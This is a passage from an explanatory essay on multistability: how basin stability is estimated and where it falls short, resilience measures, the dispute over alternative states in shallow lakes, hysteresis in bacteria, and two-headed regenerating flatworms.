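Each run either reaches A or does not, like the toss of a biased coin, so the standard error of the estimate is √(S(1 − S)/N). With S = 0.5 and N = 500, this is about 0.022. In the example above, about 276 of 500 runs started between −2 and 2 would reach the upper attractor, with a standard error of about 11 runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

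The number of variables in the system doesn't appear in the formula, so the method is practical for systems with hundreds of variables, whose basins nobody could map in full. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer it and hardly at all on the country's population.

Rare attractors are harder to measure. If S is 0.001, 500 runs will miss the attractor about three times in five, and estimating S to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 runs. Sampling also describes typical behaviour and, as *Network-induced multistability through lossy coupling and exotic solitary states* notes, is not sensitive to worst cases. An attractor with a basin stability of 0.99 may still be very close to its basin boundary in one direction.

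### Dead ends in power grids

A power grid works only while its generators turn in step, at 50 or 60 cycles per second. When a short circuit cuts the line between one generator and the grid, the generator cannot deliver the turbine's power and speeds up. If the line reconnects soon enough, the generator's angle and speed are still in the basin of the synchronous state, and it falls back into step. Otherwise, it settles into a second attractor, in which it keeps running at the wrong speed. Operators must then switch it off to prevent damage, and losing it can push other parts of the grid out of step and start a blackout.

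A year after proposing the measure, members of the same group used it to look for weak points in power grids. They generated 1,000 artificial grids, each with 135 lines and 100 nodes, half producing power and half consuming it. For each node, they drew 500 disturbances to its angle and speed, left the other 99 nodes synchronized, and counted how often the whole grid returned to synchrony. The density of disturbances therefore covered only two of the grid's 200 dimensions. This suits faults that begin in one place, although a real fault disturbs every node to some extent.

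The number of lines at a node made little difference to its basin stability on average. It mattered more whether the node was next to a dead end, a part of the grid connected to the rest by a single line. Nodes beside dead ends often had a basin stability below 0.3, because in the simulations a disturbance tended to move into the dead end and stay there. The node that was first disturbed recovered almost completely, while the one at the end of the line stayed out of step with the rest of the grid.

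The group then tried a repair on a model of the Northern European grid with 236 nodes and 320 connections. They added 27 lines to join the dead ends to nearby nodes, after which no node was in the lowest stability class. Thirty nodes became significantly more stable, but two dropped from high to fair stability, and the group could not explain why.

That result comes from simplified grids with identical machines and does not hold for every kind of equipment. In *Ambient Forcing*, Büttner, Kurths and Hellmann (2022) studied 100 artificial grids in which electronic inverters replaced heavy turbines. Some states of such a grid would break the laws of electric circuits, so they devised a way to sample only disturbances that obey those laws. In their grids, the number of lines connected to a node predicted its stability better than a classification by network position that had worked for earlier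 models.

### The shape of a basin with many dimensions

Counting returns gives the size of a basin but not its shape. A long disagreement about a ring of oscillators showed that the shape matters too. Picture n clocks in a circle, each with one hand, where each hand speeds up or slows down to reduce its difference from the hands on either side. If θᵢ is the angle of the i-th hand, then, leaving out the speed they all share,

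dθᵢ/dt = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

In one attractor, all the hands point the same way. In others, each hand is ahead of the one before by the same angle, and these angles add up to q full turns around the ring. Such a twisted state is stable if q is between −n/4 and n/4, where n is the number of clocks and q is negative for turns in the other direction. A ring of 83 clocks therefore has 41 attractors.

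In 2006 Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan ran a ring of 80 oscillators from random starting states and found that the share ending with q twists followed a bell curve, proportional to e^(−kq²). A critic could reasonably doubt this result, because covering the state space with just ten points in each direction would take 10⁸⁰ starts. Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod later calculated how far each twisted state is from the boundary of its basin, treated the basin as a cube of that size, and concluded that the shares fall off as e^(−4|q|).

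*Basins with Tentacles* (Zhang and Strogatz, 2021) settled the matter in favour of the bell curve. In a ring of 83 oscillators, the estimated basin sizes for states with fewer than seven twists had already converged after a million random starts. The error formula predicts this, because the accuracy of an estimated share doesn't depend on covering the space. Zhang and Strogatz then moved outwards from each twisted state in 1,000 random directions and recorded where they first left its basin. Nearly all the starts that lead to a twisted state were farther from it than these exit points. The cubes together contained at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space.

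They compare such a basin to an octopus, with a compact head around the attractor and long tentacles that wind between those of other basins. The tentacles hold almost all the volume. A straight line from the attractor leaves the basin and enters it again farther out. Counting shows why such basins should be common. If every basin fitted into a box half as wide as the state space in each direction, filling the space would take at least 2⁸³ basins, or about 10²⁵, but the ring has only 41.

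Groisman, De Vita and colleagues (2025), in *The size of the sync basin resolved*, explain the bell curve. The number of twists stops changing very early, before clocks on opposite sides of the ring can influence each other, so it is a sum of many almost independent contributions, and such sums follow a bell curve. Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proved the octopus picture for a related ring, in which the pull between neighbours keeps growing until their hands point in opposite directions. For large n, the share of starts that end with q twists is about √(6/(πn)) × e^(−6q²/n). With n = 83, this gives 15% for the aligned state and 14% for each of the two states with one twist.

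*Rare but stable* (2026) describes stable states in a model of particles that move around a ring while also synchronizing with one another. The basins of these states consist of a compact core without tentacles. Such a state has a basin stability of practically zero for random starts, but of 1 for disturbances small enough to stay inside the core. The probabilities of arrival and return, which Menck and colleagues called almost equivalent, therefore differ here almost as much as possible.

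### Fractal and riddled basins

Sampling works only if the simulation sends each starting point to the right attractor. Near a boundary between basins, a rounding error can push a run into the wrong one. This seems to rule out sampling for systems with fractal boundaries, such as the pendulum over three magnets, where a large part of the state space can lie close to a boundary.

Estimates of basin size can be reliable even when rounding errors make it impossible to tell where a particular start near a fractal boundary will end. Schultz and colleagues simulated a damped pendulum under a periodic push, which has four main attractors with fractal boundaries between their basins. When they rounded every calculation to fewer digits, some starts ended at a different attractor. But across 1,000 starts, most of the estimated basin stabilities, meaning the share of starts that reach each attractor,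 stayed within one standard error of the most precise estimates. Presumably the errors roughly cancelled, with about as many runs wrongly leaving each basin as wrongly entering it.

Basin size is even harder to estimate when the basin is riddled, meaning that any disc around a point in it, however small, has part of its area in another basin. A riddled basin has a definite area but contains no solid patch. Schultz and colleagues tested a mathematical rule with three attractors whose basins riddle one another. Their estimates varied by up to 50% with the number of digits, and did not steadily converge as digits were added. The estimates were steady only for starting points close to an attractor, where that attractor's basin takes up nearly all of the area.

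The end state of a riddled basin is not an attractor in the sense used so far, because some starts next to it lead elsewhere. Schultz and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only that the basin have positive volume. A system could reach such an end state from half of all starts, and so do well on plasticity, even though any disturbance, however small, could prevent its return.

For practical work, they suggest repeating the estimate with fewer digits. If the result changes by less than the sampling error, rounding is not a problem. This check is useful because the calculation itself can make boundaries look fractal. Groisman cites work by Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani on packed spheres, in which standard numerical methods assigned starting points to the wrong basins and made smooth boundaries look fractal. Some fractal boundaries do seem to be real. *Basin Metamorphosis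 in Coupled Phase Oscillators* (2026) reports that the boundaries in a ring of 80 oscillators become increasingly fractal as one parameter of the coupling rises.

### What happens on the way

Basin stability counts a run as a success if it ends in the right place, whatever happens along the way. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, use a penguin skiing down a mountain to illustrate the problem. From some starting points, it goes over a cliff and slides the rest of the way to the finish on its back. They propose also measuring survivability, the probability that a system stays within a desirable region up to a given time. Estimating it takes the same kind of sampling, but a run fails as soon as it leaves the region.

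Survivability can fall while basin stability stays the same. In a simple model of the carbon cycle, Hellmann and colleagues counted any state with almost no carbon left on land as a desert in which civilization would collapse. The more carbon people took from the land each year, the more runs passed through a desert before recovering, so survivability fell. Over much of the range of removal rates, the model had only one attractor, so every run still ended there and basin stability did not change. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) combines the two ideas by counting only those returns that avoid a forbidden region or finish within a set time.

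Survivability can be measured even when the desirable region contains no attractor. Hellmann and colleagues also simulated networks of 16 model neurons in which all the neurons eventually fired together, whatever the starting state. In the brain, this synchrony corresponds to an epileptic seizure. Healthy activity was the irregular firing that came before it, which lasted much longer in networks with an intermediate number of connections than in very sparse or very dense ones.

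### Is the attractor with the largest basin the goal?

Basin stability can be used to argue that a system with several attractors has a single goal. On this argument, a system has a goal to the extent that it reaches the same outcome from many starting points and despite many disturbances, and basin stability measures that extent. The attractor with the highest basin stability is therefore the system's goal, and settling into any other is a failure to reach it. This would give the single-goal reading something it has so far lacked, a way to pick out one attractor from a feature of the system, without referring to anyone's intentions.

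The neurons are a counterexample, because their seizure state has a basin stability of 1, which by this argument would make a seizure the network's goal. Other failure states also have wide basins. For a badly placed node in a power grid, more than 70% of the sampled disturbances led to a state that can cause a blackout. In Menck and colleagues' simple model of the Amazon, forest grows back only if its cover is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and every level of cover from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the trees die out in 60% of cases. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (Wunderling, Gelbrecht and colleagues, 2020) links five parts of the climate system, including the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon. Each part follows the equation with x − x³ and a push that grows with global temperature. At more than 4 °C of warming, the largest basin belonged to the state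 in which four or all five parts had tipped into their damaged condition. If a wide basin were enough to make a state the goal, death would be the goal of nearly every organism, since almost any random rearrangement of its parts would kill it.

Many goals, however, can be reached from very few starting points. Suppose a homing pigeon can find its loft from anywhere within 500 kilometres, an area covering about 0.15% of the Earth's surface. The loft is still the pigeon's goal, even though a pigeon released from most other places would come down in the sea.

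A large basin can also reflect how the starts were counted rather than a tendency to steer towards that state over another. In Groisman's version of the ring of clocks, the number of twists stays fixed for almost every start. The clocks only even out the spacing between their hands. The aligned state has the largest basin because more random arrangements start with no net twist, and changing the strength of the pull between neighbours would not change its share. Its lead is also very narrow. It gets 15% of the starts and the two single-twist states together get 28%, so grouping the attractors by number of twists, regardless of direction, would give the single-twist group the largest basin.

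Defenders of the argument can reply that these examples use the wrong density. The density should cover the disturbances that the system actually meets. Nobody releases pigeons at random points on the globe, and nothing in nature shuffles an organism's molecules. In work on basin stability, *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks* similarly notes that the right measure of stability depends on which disturbances occur. A pigeon released from a realistic place nearly always gets home, and a power grid recovers from nearly all the disturbances of an ordinary day.

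This is a good reply to the pigeon example, but it does not help to choose between attractors, because disturbances move a system from wherever it already is. In the equation with h = 0.2, suppose that each disturbance moves x by up to 0.5 in either direction. A system at 1.09 or −0.88 then always returns to where it was, so both attractors have a basin stability of 1. If the disturbances are twice as large, the basin stabilities are 1 and 0.83, respectively. With random starts, the attractors' shares added up to 1, but with realistic disturbances each attractor has its own probability of return, and several of these can be close to 1 at once. This fits the conditional-goals reading at least as well as the single-goal reading.

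The reply doesn't exclude failure states either. A dead animal stays dead under every disturbance it is likely to meet, and a forest that has turned into savanna may stay savanna through many wet years. Because the density now describes the surroundings, moving a system can also change its supposed goal without changing the system. By this measure, a pigeon shipped across an ocean would no longer have its loft as a goal, even though it might well try to fly back to it.

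Under continual noise, the time a system spends near each attractor depends on the heights of the barriers between basins as well as the widths of the basins. With h = 0.2, the barrier out of the lower basin is only about a sixth as high as the barrier out of the upper one, so under weak noise the system eventually spends most of its time near 1.09, wherever it started.

Engineers avoid the problem by choosing the goal first. Brzeski, Lazarek and colleagues (2016), in *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch*, studied machines such as a pendulum hung from a vibrating mass to damp it. The pendulum can settle into several motions, only one of which damps the vibration well. They drew starts from the states the machine can reach in practice, varied its settings within the precision of the measurements, and treated every attractor except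 the wanted one as a risk of failure. The probability of reaching one of the pendulum's motions was 97% when the frequency of the vibration lay between 1.8 and 2.0 in their units, and every run reached it between 1.95 and 2.05. An engineer must choose the wanted motion before using these figures to decide how precisely to set the frequency.

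## Speed of recovery and size of disturbance absorbed

Basin stability doesn't measure how long a system takes to recover, or the smallest disturbance that could prevent recovery. Ecologists measure both, and call both "resilience".

The distinction comes from the ecologist C. S. Holling, whose 1973 paper *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* used "stability" for a system's ability to return quickly to equilibrium after a disturbance, and "resilience" for its ability to absorb disturbances and persist. His 1996 paper *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* introduced the names that ecologists use now. Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to an attractor after a small disturbance, and ecological resilience is how large a disturbance it can absorb before it moves to another attractor.

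### When the two measures disagree

Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of Dynamical Systems*, define more than twenty indicators of resilience. For a system dx/dt = f(x) that rests at an attractor x*, the simplest indicator of each kind is:

engineering resilience = −Re(λ), where λ is the leading eigenvalue of Df(x*)

ecological resilience = the shortest distance from x* to the basin boundary

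Df(x*) is the matrix of the slopes of f at the attractor. The real part of each eigenvalue, Re(λ), is the rate at which a small displacement grows or shrinks, leaving out any oscillation. The leading eigenvalue belongs to the displacement that shrinks most slowly, so it determines the speed of the last part of the recovery. With a single variable, it is the slope of f at the attractor.

In the equation dx/dt = h + x − x³, the two measures always rank the attractors in the same order. When h is 0.2, the upper attractor has a return rate of 2.55 and lies 1.30 from the boundary, while the lower one has a return rate of 1.32 and lies 0.67 from it. Both values are about 1.9 times as large for the upper attractor, and the two ratios are equal for every h that gives two attractors.

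Other systems behave differently. Suppose that x obeys

dx/dt = −10x below x = 1

dx/dt = −0.5(x − 6) above x = 1

The attractors are 0 and 6, and the boundary between their basins is at 1.

| | State 0 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate | 10 | 0.5 |
| Time to undo 99% of a displacement | 0.46 | 9.2 |
| Single push needed to reach the boundary | 1 | 5 |
| Steady push needed to reach the boundary | 10 | 2.5 |
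| Height of the barrier | 5 | 6.25 |

The system recovers 20 times faster at state 0, but at state 6 it withstands a single push five times as large towards the boundary. If the system is moved two units towards the boundary, it drifts back if it started at 6 but moves permanently to 6 if it started at 0.

The ranking reverses again if the push is steady. State 0 then withstands a push four times as strong, because the pull back towards 0 reaches 10 just before the boundary, while the pull back towards 6 never exceeds 2.5. The last row of the table treats the system as a ball in a landscape whose slopes equal these pulls. Holling proposed a measure of this kind, the height of the lowest point on the basin's rim, alongside the area of the basin. By height, state 6 is only 25% ahead. How hard a state is to dislodge therefore depends on the kind of disturbance.

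Speed of recovery also matters when disturbances come in quick succession. Suppose something pushes the system two units away from 6, towards the boundary, once every time unit. One push is harmless, but the system has not fully recovered when the next arrives, and the ninth push takes it across the boundary. If the pushes come half as often, the displacement never exceeds 3.2, so the system stays in the basin.

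The distance from an attractor to the boundary, like the size of a basin, depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a lake has attractors at 10 and 100 units of algae, with the boundary at 40. The attractor at 100 is 60 units from the boundary, and the attractor at 10 is only 30 units from it. But algae multiply, so a biologist might prefer a logarithmic scale, which measures ratios. On that scale the attractor at 10 is farther away, because algae must increase fourfold to get from 10 to the boundary but fall only by a factor of 2.5 to get there from 100. The return rate is the same on both scales.

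The return rate, however, describes only the end of a recovery. Krakovská and colleagues compare three two-variable systems that all have a return rate of 1. In one, every displacement shrinks from the start. In another, a displacement in one variable disturbs the other so strongly that the total displacement grows by about 28% before it shrinks.

### Holling's case against constancy

Holling cared about the distinction for a practical reason. He thought that managing forests and fisheries for a constant yield made them less able to survive a shock. His main example was the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that feeds on the fir forests of eastern Canada. Predators and parasites usually keep it very rare. When several dry years coincide with a forest full of mature fir, the budworm escapes their control and kills most of the fir, and then its own numbers collapse. Holling counted six such outbreaks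 since the early 1700s. Fir crowds out spruce and birch between outbreaks, so the outbreaks keep all three kinds of tree in the forest. Holling called the community highly unstable and, for that reason, enormously resilient.

This judgment depends on what counts as the same state. The budworm population leaves its low equilibrium in every outbreak, so anyone who takes that equilibrium as the state to preserve will see repeated failures. Holling saw persistence because he looked at the relationships between the species, which survive the whole cycle. The same choice about which states to group together arose with Flint's valley of several low points.

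In the 1950s and 1960s, managers sprayed insecticide to suppress the budworm. According to Holling, this protected the pulp and paper industry for a time, but left large areas of forest vulnerable to a worse outbreak than any before. He describes a similar effect in African grasslands. Wild herds grazed them in intense bursts, which allowed deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses to survive among more productive ones. When ranchers replaced these bursts with steady, moderate grazing, the productive grasses took over, and a drought could then turn the land to shrub.

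Holling concluded that reducing the variability of a living system inevitably reduces its resilience. As further evidence, he compared the ranges of body temperature that animals can survive: about 40 °C for cold-blooded land animals, 30 °C for cold-blooded aquatic animals, and 20 °C for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature closely. The pattern fits his claim, but "inevitably" is too strong. The three groups also differ in many other ways, and a trade-off is not mathematically necessary, because the speed of recovery and the size of disturbance absorbed rise together in the equation with x − x³.

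### Clear and turbid lakes

Shallow lakes are the standard example of an ecosystem with two attractors. In 1993, *Alternative equilibria in shallow lakes* proposed that such lakes can be either clear and full of underwater plants or turbid and full of algae over the same range of nutrient concentrations.

Each state maintains itself. In a clear lake, plants hold the sediment down, and some release chemicals that inhibit algae. They also shelter zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. This keeps the water clear enough for the plants to get the light they need. In a turbid lake, algae block the light, so young plants die on the bottom. Without plants, waves stir up the mud and fish eat the zooplankton, so more algae survive.

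A lake can stay either clear or turbid at the same nutrient level, as an invented example shows. Suppose plants survive only if algae stay below 30 units, and algae settle at 10% of the nutrient level in a lake with plants and at 50% in a lake without them. At a nutrient level of 100, a clear lake with plants has 10 units of algae, so its plants survive. A turbid lake without plants has 50 units, so none can establish themselves. Both states can persist at any nutrient level between 60 and 300. Below 60 only the clear state is possible, and above 300 only the turbid one.

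The same numbers show how a lake can lose ecological resilience without looking much different. At a nutrient level of 100, it would take a lasting bloom of 20 more units of algae to kill the clear lake's plants. At 250, the lake has 25 units of algae and is still clear, but a lasting bloom of five more units would kill the plants.

### Adding bass to a lake

A manager can't easily measure the distance to a basin boundary, because finding the boundary means crossing it. The return rate is easier to observe, and a fall in it can serve as a warning that an attractor is weakening. In the equation with x − x³, lowering h brings the upper attractor and the boundary together until they meet and vanish at about h = −0.385. The return rate is 2 and the distance is 1 at h = 0. They fall to 0.86 and 0.45 at h = −0.3, and to 0.19 and 0.11 at h = −0.38. The two measures can rank different attractors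 in opposite orders, but both fall as a single attractor approaches this kind of disappearance. Van Kan, Jegminat and Donges (2021), in *Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data*, found the same slowing near the thresholds of a model of the Amazon rainforest.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, looked for this slowing in a whole lake. Small fish that eat zooplankton dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass to prey on them. The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009. They left a neighbouring lake, already dominated by bass, unaltered. For three summers they sampled fish, zooplankton and algae in both lakes, and every five minutes floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment that indicates how much algae there is.

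The added bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young bass. As these grew, the small fish hid in the shallows, gathered in shoals, and then declined. By about the middle of August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and chlorophyll. Carpenter and colleagues had signs of this change more than a year before it was complete. In July 2009, the return rate of chlorophyll after small fluctuations fell almost to zero in the lake with added bass, and the variance of chlorophyll rose well above that in the other lake.

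The neighbouring lake makes it unlikely that the weather caused these signs. But the experiment changed only one lake, under conditions chosen to make warnings easy to detect, and the shift was from one set of fish to another rather than from plants to algae. It also did not test whether the change could be reversed, so it is stronger evidence for slower recovery during a shift than for two attractors under the same conditions. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* examined nine long-term datasets from ordinary lake monitoring and found that many accepted shifts did not meet the criteria for a transition between alternative states, and that most warning signals performed poorly.

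### How common are alternative states?

Davidson and Sayer describe a much larger test of the theory, with data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and North America. In any one year, lakes with similar nutrient levels have very different amounts of algae, which could mean either that there are two states or that lakes vary a lot from year to year. Averages over several years should form two clusters if there are two states, but move closer to a single line if there is only yearly variation.

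With five-year averages, the data fell closer to a single line. Nutrients accounted for more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll, and there was no sign of two clusters. The researchers had first tested the method on simulated lakes, including some that switched between states, and it distinguished data with two states from data without them. Sediments from three lakes also showed decades of gradual change before the plants disappeared.

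This is strong evidence that shallow lakes do not usually have two states. The evidence is weaker for intermediate nutrient levels, where the theory predicts two states, because only 27 of the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages were in that range. The results for those 27 lakes also showed no clusters, but they were much less certain.

Attempts to restore lakes give a more direct test, since removing plankton-eating fish or adding predators pushes a turbid lake towards the clear state. If the clear state is an attractor, the lake should stay there. Many of the lakes cleared, but those where nutrient levels remained high usually became turbid again within five to ten years. Graeber, a co-author of the 902-lake analysis, concludes in *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) that adding predatory fish cannot keep a lake clear in the long term and that only lower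 nutrient inputs can. The lakes' slow return may explain why the theory seemed so convincing, since a system that has one attractor and returns to it slowly can look as if it has two when observed for only three years.

The dispute extends beyond lakes. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, combined 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured impacts on ecosystems. Stronger pressures generally had larger effects, but the data rarely showed a threshold at which the response suddenly changed. Hillebrand and colleagues argue that ecologists should stop expecting to find thresholds that managers can use. Other ecologists replied in 2021 that the accumulated evidence for thresholds was sound, though they welcomed the new method. Pooling data can hide thresholds. If a hundred lakes each change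 abruptly, but at different nutrient levels, their average changes smoothly. The theory of alternative states could then still be right, but the lakes would share no single threshold that managers could use as a safe limit.

Some of the best recent evidence for alternative states comes from forests. *Positive feedbacks and alternative stable states in forest leaf types* reports that temperate forests of the Northern Hemisphere are mostly evergreen or mostly deciduous more often than the environment alone can explain. Trees surrounded by their own leaf type grew 4–43% faster, and new trees of that type established themselves at four to seven times the rate. In simulations, these advantages were enough to produce two stable states. Nobody has watched a forest settle into both states under the same conditions, which would take centuries, so the conclusion depends partly on the simulations.

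Ecologists still disagree about whether lakes have alternative stable states. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* found that Lake Sanabria in Spain met some of the usual criteria for a shift between such states, but that its record was too short to test them all. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, still treats shallow lakes as the classic case. Particular lakes may have two states, but the evidence no longer supports assuming that an untested shallow lake does.

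### Does a lake have a goal?

Nagel's test of persistence does not distinguish between the two kinds of resilience, which are how strongly a system is held near an attractor and how hard it is to dislodge. Which attractor is most resilient depends on the measure. In the two-rate example, it is state 0 by speed of recovery, state 6 by resistance to a single push, and state 0 by resistance to a steady push. If the goal were defined as the most resilient attractor, the choice of measure would therefore determine the goal.

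Even if all the measures agreed, they would not make clear water the goal of a lake. A lake that stays turbid despite every attempt to restore it is very resilient, but that does not make turbidity its goal. Clear water is the goal of the people who swim in the lake or manage it. Holling likewise used the phrase "performance goal" for a device engineered for a task, and contrasted such devices with ecosystems, for which he thought persistence mattered more than constancy.

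Some ecologists have described ecosystems in more purposeful terms. Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, discusses G. Evelyn Hutchinson's idea of ecosystems as self-regulating "circular causal systems", in which the effects of a change act back on its causes. Eugene Odum went further in 1969 and described ecosystem development as a strategy that leads towards greater protection from disturbances in the surroundings. If that is the goal, a lake that stays turbid despite disturbances has achieved it as fully as one that stays clear. Heylighen's definition of a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium gives a similar result. Both states of a lake are kept far from equilibrium by a constant supply of sunlight, so a lake with two attractors would have clear water as its goal in one basin and turbid water in the other.

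Natural selection doesn't readily show which state of a lake should count as its goal. Holling borrowed from the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin the idea that evolution is a game in which the only reward is to stay in it. This makes persistence a plausible goal for organisms, whose ancestors survived and reproduced, but a lake has no offspring to inherit whatever kept it clear. The plants in the lake do have ancestors, and they benefit from clear water. The same is true of the algae, except that they benefit from the conditions that keep the plants out.

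The 902-lake analysis suggests that most shallow lakes have only one attractor at each nutrient level. If so, such a lake has only one candidate for its goal at a given nutrient level, but that candidate would change whenever upstream farmers changed how much fertilizer they used.

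## Hysteresis and the dependence of the end state on history

If those farmers later used less fertilizer, a lake with one attractor at each nutrient level would go back through the same states in reverse order. A system with two attractors might not, because its present state can depend on past conditions, so reversing a change doesn't always reverse its effect. This dependence is called hysteresis. It makes it hard to infer a system's goal from its rules and surroundings, because two systems can share both and still head for different end states.

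### Raising and lowering the push

Take the equation dx/dt = h + x − x³ again, and raise h slowly from −0.5 to 0.5, giving x time to settle at every step. Then lower h just as slowly.

| h | Resting value of x while h rises | Resting value of x while h falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

As h rises, x increases from −1.19 to about −0.58. The lower attractor disappears when h passes 0.385, and x jumps to the upper one at about 1.15. Lowering h to 0.38 does not bring x back down, because the upper attractor still exists. It disappears when h falls below −0.385, and x then jumps down. Between these two values of h, the equation and h alone do not determine x, so one also has to know which end of the range h came from, or measure x.

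### State, conditions and rules

A push can change three different things. Suppose x rests at −1 with h at zero.

Someone might change the state, by moving x past the boundary at zero. It then goes on to +1.

Someone might instead change the conditions by raising h to 0.5 for a while and then setting it back to zero. If h stays up for less than about five time units, x is still negative when h returns to zero, so x goes back to −1. If h stays up for longer, x has crossed zero and goes on to +1, even though the conditions are the same as they were at the start.

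The third possibility is a change in the rules. If the equation is written as dx/dt = h + ax − x³, where a has been 1 until now, the jumps occur at h = ±2(a/3)^(3/2), which is ±0.385 for a = 1 and ±0.136 for a = 0.5. When a is zero or negative, each h has only one attractor, so there is no hysteresis. The distinction between rules and conditions is partly a matter of convenience, since an experimenter who can adjust a with a dial could also call it a condition.

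One can test whether a push changed a system's rules by returning the system to its old state under the old conditions. If it stays there, the old attractor still exists, and a change of state is enough to explain what happened. If it leaves, the rules have changed.

### Bacteria at the same inducer level

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, but it makes the proteins for this only when a group of three genes, the lac operon, is switched on. A protein called the repressor normally keeps these genes off. One of the three genes codes for a permease, which carries lactose and similar molecules into the cell. Experimenters often use TMG, a lactose-like molecule that enters through the permease and disables the repressor, but that the cell cannot digest. Once a little TMG is inside, the cell makes permease, which brings in more TMG, which disables more repressor.

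This feedback keeps the genes on at TMG levels too low to switch them on. Novick and Weiner showed this in 1957. *Waddington's Landscapes in the Bacterial World* reports that a low concentration of inducer had no effect on a fresh culture, but when they moved an already induced culture into the same concentration, some of its cells stayed induced. They used the term "maintenance" concentration for one that preserves whichever state the cells are in. *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* explains that only induced cells already have the permease to gather enough TMG.

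In *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli* (2004), Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues measured the whole range of TMG levels over which both states persist. They gave the bacteria a gene for a green fluorescent protein that switches on together with the lac operon. They grew one culture overnight with plenty of TMG, so that every cell was induced, and another with none. Then they moved samples of both into fresh media with various amounts of TMG, let them grow for 20 hours and photographed about 1,000 cells from each sample.

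Almost all the cells ended up uninduced (off) below 3 micromolar and induced (on) above 30, whatever their history. Between these concentrations, their end state depended on their starting state. Induced cells glowed more than a hundred times as brightly as uninduced ones, and no cell settled in between. The boundaries weren't sharp, because chance events inside a cell can switch it. At 18 micromolar, a culture that had started uninduced contained both kinds of cell after 20 hours.

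They also changed the system's rules by putting small rings of DNA with extra binding sites for the repressor into some bacteria. This left less repressor to act on the lac operon. In normal cells, the operon is about 170 times as active at full activity as under complete repression. Four extra rings lowered this ratio to 50, and the cells still jumped between off and on. Twenty-five rings lowered it to 5, and brightness rose smoothly with TMG, as their model had predicted for any ratio below 9. In these cells, the gap between the two states had closed, much as it does in the equation when *a* falls to zero.

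Whether the bacteria have two stable states under the same conditions depends heavily on what they are eating. In the TMG experiments, they live on succinate. According to *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli* (2007), early studies found bistability with a mixture of lactose and glucose but not with lactose alone, and later work with fluorescent cells found it with neither. So bistability in this textbook example is well established for TMG, which the cells cannot eat, but doubtful for lactose, the sugar that the operon evolved to handle.

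### The sweep as a test

Ozbudak and colleagues prepared cells at both extremes and moved them to the levels in between, which tests for hysteresis faster than sweeping a single culture up and down. An experimenter with only one copy of a system has to do the sweep, for instance by raising and then lowering the nutrients in a lake, or by changing a language-model agent's instructions step by step and then changing them back. If the outward and return paths coincide, the test has found only one attractor at each setting, but if they form a loop, there may be two.

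Slow recovery can also produce a loop. The equation dx/dt = h − x has only one attractor, at x = h. But if h rises and then falls by 0.1 per time unit, x lags 0.1 behind it in both directions, so the two paths are 0.2 apart. Halving the speed of the sweep halves this gap. In the equation dx/dt = h + x − x³, a slower sweep also narrows the loop, but its two jumps remain at least about 0.77 apart in h.

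A sweep can also be too slow if the system is noisy. *Is Transcriptional Regulation of Metabolic Pathways an Optimal Strategy for Fitness?* notes that chance events make both states of a cell temporary in principle, though the time before a spontaneous switch varies enormously. Given long enough at each setting, a noisy system visits both attractors, and its state no longer depends on its history. The sweep therefore has to be slow compared with recovery but fast compared with spontaneous switching, and in some systems no sweep rate meets both conditions.

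Averages can hide the jumps, as they can when ecologists pool data from many lakes. The average brightness of a bacterial culture would have changed smoothly with TMG, even though every cell was either on or off. But finding two groups of cells does not prove that the system has two steady states, because noise can produce two groups in a system that would have only one steady state without it. *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback* shows this in models of the same operon. It checks by starting populations with every cell on or every cell off and measuring what fraction is off after a set time. A sweep can also miss an attractor if neither end of the range leads into its basin.

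### Flatworms with two heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. When the head and tail are cut off, the middle piece normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. In 2010 Oviedo and colleagues reported that some pieces of the species *Dugesia japonica* grew a head at each end after treatment with a substance that blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells pass ions to one another. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* recounts that when the experimenters cut these worms again in plain water, long after the blocker had left the tissue, the two-headed form came back.

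In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) kept nearly 600 middle pieces of worms in octanol, a gap-junction blocker, for the first three days after cutting and then in water. After three weeks, 25% had two heads, 72% looked normal and about 3% had no eyes, and the researchers then cut the survivors again. They had at first thought the blocker had failed on the worms that grew a single head.

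| Worms | After the new cut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | Water | 100% of 100 two-headed |
| Normal-looking | Water | 23% of 155 two-headed |
| Normal-looking | Octanol again | 24.5% of 439 two-headed |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 34% of 102 one-headed |
| Normal-looking | SCH-28080 | 1% of 100 two-headed |

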